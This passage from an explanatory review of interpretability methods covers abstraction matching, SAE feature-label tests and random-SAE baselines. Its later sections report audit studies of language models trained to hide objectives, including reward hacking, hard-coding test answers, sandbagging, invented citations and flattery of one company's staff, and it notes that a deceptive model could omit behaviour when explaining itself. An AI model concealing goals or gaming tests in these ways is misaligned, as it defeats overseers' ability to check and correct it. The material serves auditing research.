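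- On the second, they are shark, whale and dolphin. The hierarchy puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, so the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.97 bits remain.
- On the third, they are elephant, mushroom and mouse, which belong to three different groups. All 1.37 bits remain.

The researchers call this reduction in uncertainty the abstraction match. They tested it on a classifier with 100 classes in 20 groups and an accuracy of 67.7%. In nearly half of its decisions, the classifier was confident in one class or at least in one group. These decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes, so most mistakes were not confusions between classes in the same group. In half of the mistakes, the classifier gave some probability to at least four unrelated concepts. Its uncertainty matched the groups much better for pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, where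 74% of it disappeared when classes were combined into their groups.

A poor match could be the fault of either the model or the hierarchy. This hierarchy gives every group exactly five classes, which splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups. It also separates sharks from whales for biological reasons that are hard to see in 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Someone has to decide whether the intended concept is biological or visual before the mismatch can count as an error.

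Three researchers tried the method on language models that fill in a missing word, such as a person's profession. An ordinary test would have marked a model wrong for calling a composer a photographer, but the hierarchy showed that all of the model's probability fell on kinds of artist. They also found that a model often divided its probability between "lawyer" and "painter". They suspected, but did not check, that the two words occurred together in the training text.

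Four experts in medical coding used the same tool to examine labels people had given to hospital records. They found many codes for "other" or "unspecified" conditions, which a model trained on these records might learn to overuse. This check is useful before training because the labels are supposed to represent the intended concept.

The study had only seven experts and no rival tool for comparison, so it can't show that the method finds more faults than other checks. The method also reveals little about a model that is confident and correct, because there is no confusion to analyse. For example, the engineer's network may give its diagnosis with high confidence whenever it detects the hospital's tag.

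### How a feature gets its label

Someone checking whether a photo classifier has learned to recognize horses knows what a horse is before she starts. With a language model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) first splits the model's activations into features, and only then does software write a label for each one.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) label each feature in the usual way, by collecting up to 15 passages that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common. They test the label much as Renzulli and colleagues tested their names for X-ray features. A second copy of the language model uses only the label to judge which of 100 other passages activate the feature. Half of them do, and the label's score is the share of passages the model judges correctly.

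A label can be wrong in several ways. If the strongest passages all come from legal contracts, the label may be "contracts" even though the feature responds to any formal promise, which makes the label too narrow. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give an example of a label that is too broad. The feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under her belt", but its label was just "belt". They propose four tests:

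| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether new texts written to fit the label activate the feature |
| Responsiveness | Whether existing texts that fit the label activate it more than other texts do |
| Purity | Whether its strongest activations occur only on texts that fit the label |
| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's strength makes the model write more text that fits the label |

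The "belt" label did well on responsiveness and purity because the existing texts that strongly activated the feature did contain the word. It did badly on clarity because a language model asked to write about belts will probably describe clothing, which does not activate the feature. Another feature's label had low purity because it described the feature's main meaning correctly but omitted others.

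Clarity is |2*q* − 1|, where *q* is the chance that a text written for the label activates the feature more than a random text does. If *q* is 0.9, clarity is 0.8, and if *q* is 0.5, it is 0. Faithfulness compares the model's output when the feature is switched off with its output when the feature is set to various strengths. If 10% of outputs fit the label when the feature is off and 40% fit at the best strength, the score is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.33.

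Using only one test can favour one kind of error. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that tests that generate new texts, such as clarity, penalise labels that are too broad but may accept slightly narrow ones. Tests that check whether a label matches existing texts, like the one Korznikov and colleagues use, do the reverse. Puri and colleagues found this problem in a set of published labels whose makers had optimised them for a single test. The top 10% of labels on that test were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

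### What a feature responds to and what it does

A label based on the texts that activate a feature can also miss the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on texts about business and competition. Its label might be "business competition", but strengthening the feature makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which explains both the texts that activate it and its effect on the output.

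Two proposed methods label a feature's effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. This gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and a language model writes a label from the highest- and lowest-scoring words. The second strengthens the feature while the model processes random texts, and records which words become more or less likely.

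To test a label, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model generated text, then did the same with two random features. They gave a language model the label and the three sets of texts, and had it choose the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one set of SAE features, labels based on activating texts led to the right choice 49.2% of the time, and labels based on word scores 56.5%. The labels based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

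This is the difference between representing a concept and using it. The label "business competition" describes what the model represents, so it can help someone detect when the model is reading about business. It would mislead someone who wants to change what the model writes, because she needs a label that describes how the model uses the concept.

People take little part in any of this, so these scores need the same caution as the automatic names for X-ray features.

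### Scores that random features can reach

A label that predicts a feature's activity well may still describe something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the labels for these models' features scored about as well as the labels for trained models' features.

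Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model but made part of the SAE random. In one version, they let each feature's decoder direction move only a little from its random starting point during training. The feature labels averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. In another version, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and about 30% of the features still had labels that scored above 0.7.

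The first result is less damaging than it sounds, because "a little" meant keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. A direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to the starting direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The partly random SAE could therefore still learn a lot. The version with a random encoder is a stricter test, and it did clearly worse.

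The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of a few of 3,200 known features. Some features were common and others rare, as in real text. Four types of SAE rebuilt the activations about equally well, capturing 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A search for a rare concept among an SAE's features could therefore fail even if the model represents the concept.

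A label can still be correct despite these results. If a feature with a random direction is active on phrases about deadlines, a label saying so is true, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the language model itself has a separate component for deadlines. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that anyone proposing a new type of SAE compare it with their random versions.

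### Searching for a hidden objective

Planted signals showed whether people could find a fault in an image model, and researchers have since done something similar with language models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the system that grades a model in training without doing what its makers want. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective.

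This is a better result than most of the experiments with saliency maps, and the teams had no suspicion to start from. But with only four teams and one model, it is hard to tell how much the result depended on their tools and how much on their skill. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who recount the experiment in *AuditBench*, add that people can't repeat such a search once they know the answer. They also cite a later game in which teams without access to the models' internals could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

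Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess it.

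The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the model under investigation in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unfinished texts for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
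| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model must use for its replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. One of them, which has the model write the user's message, exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The model often invented a user who worked there, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, whereas none of the tools that use activations helped.

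SAE features helped the agent little overall, but they were useful in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. With SAE features it succeeded in 8, because features for regulation and criticism of government gave it topics to ask about. Several other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. On the models trained more strongly against confessing, tools that use activations made the agent slightly worse on average.

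Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. Its SAE features included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions. A programmer might have connected that feature to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for it.

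The experiment therefore tests how well one agent uses a tool, so its results may understate what the tool could do for a skilled person or a more capable agent. Sheshadri and colleagues also took the SAE features from only 50 general prompts, so a concept that came up in none of them would be hard to find. But they trained each behaviour into its model directly, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

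### A model that teaches its own concept

In all these checks, people examine the model. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest asking a large language model (LLM) to teach them, in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In what they call agentic interpretability, the model talks with a person, keeps track of what she has understood, and adapts its explanations and examples to her.

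One use is to help a person learn one of the model's own concepts, such as what it counts as a good answer. After the conversation, the person sees new answers and predicts whether the model would rate each one as good. Her score is the share of predictions that match the model's ratings. If she has learned that the model rates flowery answers highly, for example, she should score higher than she did before the conversation. Kim and colleagues propose this use but report no experiment.

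The test measures whether she can predict the learned concept, so she still has to decide whether that concept is the intended one, for example whether flowery answers are good answers. She could also score well while misunderstanding the concept. If the model's stated criterion is good support, but its ratings depend on length, she will still do well when most of the long answers in the test are also well supported. As with the tag and the disease, the test needs examples that separate length from support, such as short answers with good support.

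The lesson depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could leave out important behaviour, and recommend methods that examine the model's internals when the stakes are high. The test gives some protection because it compares the person's predictions with the model's behaviour, not with its explanation. A false explanation should lower her score if the test examples include behaviour that contradicts it. The test gives no protection against behaviour that the explanation omits and the examples never trigger, or against a model that changes its ratings to fit its explanation.

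A model's account of itself can also be honest but wrong. Kim and colleagues compare this to native speakers, who use grammar correctly but often can't explain the rules. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. If the model's account is that it ignores length when rating answers, for instance, researchers could suppress its signal for length and see whether the ratings change.
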